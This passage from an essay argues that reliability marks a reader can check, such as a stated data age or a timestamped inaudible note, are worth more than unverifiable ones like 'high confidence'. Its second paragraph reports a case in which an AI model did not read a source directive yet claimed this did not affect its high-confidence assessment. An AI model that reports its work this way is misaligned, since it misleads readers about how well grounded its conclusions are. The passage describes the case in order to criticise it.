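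A mark relies less on reputation when the reader can check it. If a transcript has "[inaudible for half a second: truck noise]", the nurse can play that half-second, so it doesn't matter that the form comes from the courts. "High confidence" gives a reader nothing to check, so the reader has to trust whoever wrote it. A prompt by Joohn Choe, which inspired Moore's, shows the same contrast. According to an entry in Moore's archive, *R0054/2026-03-31/C001/SRC01/E01* (2026), it tells the model to act as a "Senior All-Source Intelligence Analyst", a title that adds no information to the answer. It also tells the model to state how many months old its data is, which a reader can verify and use.

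Moore's first report contained a mark of this checkable kind. The list of gaps near its end included a note that the model had not been able to read the directive, and that this did "not materially affect the assessment". If the verdict had been marked "directive not read" instead of "high confidence", a doubtful reader would have known to open the PDF, where the word "remote" appears on page 5.
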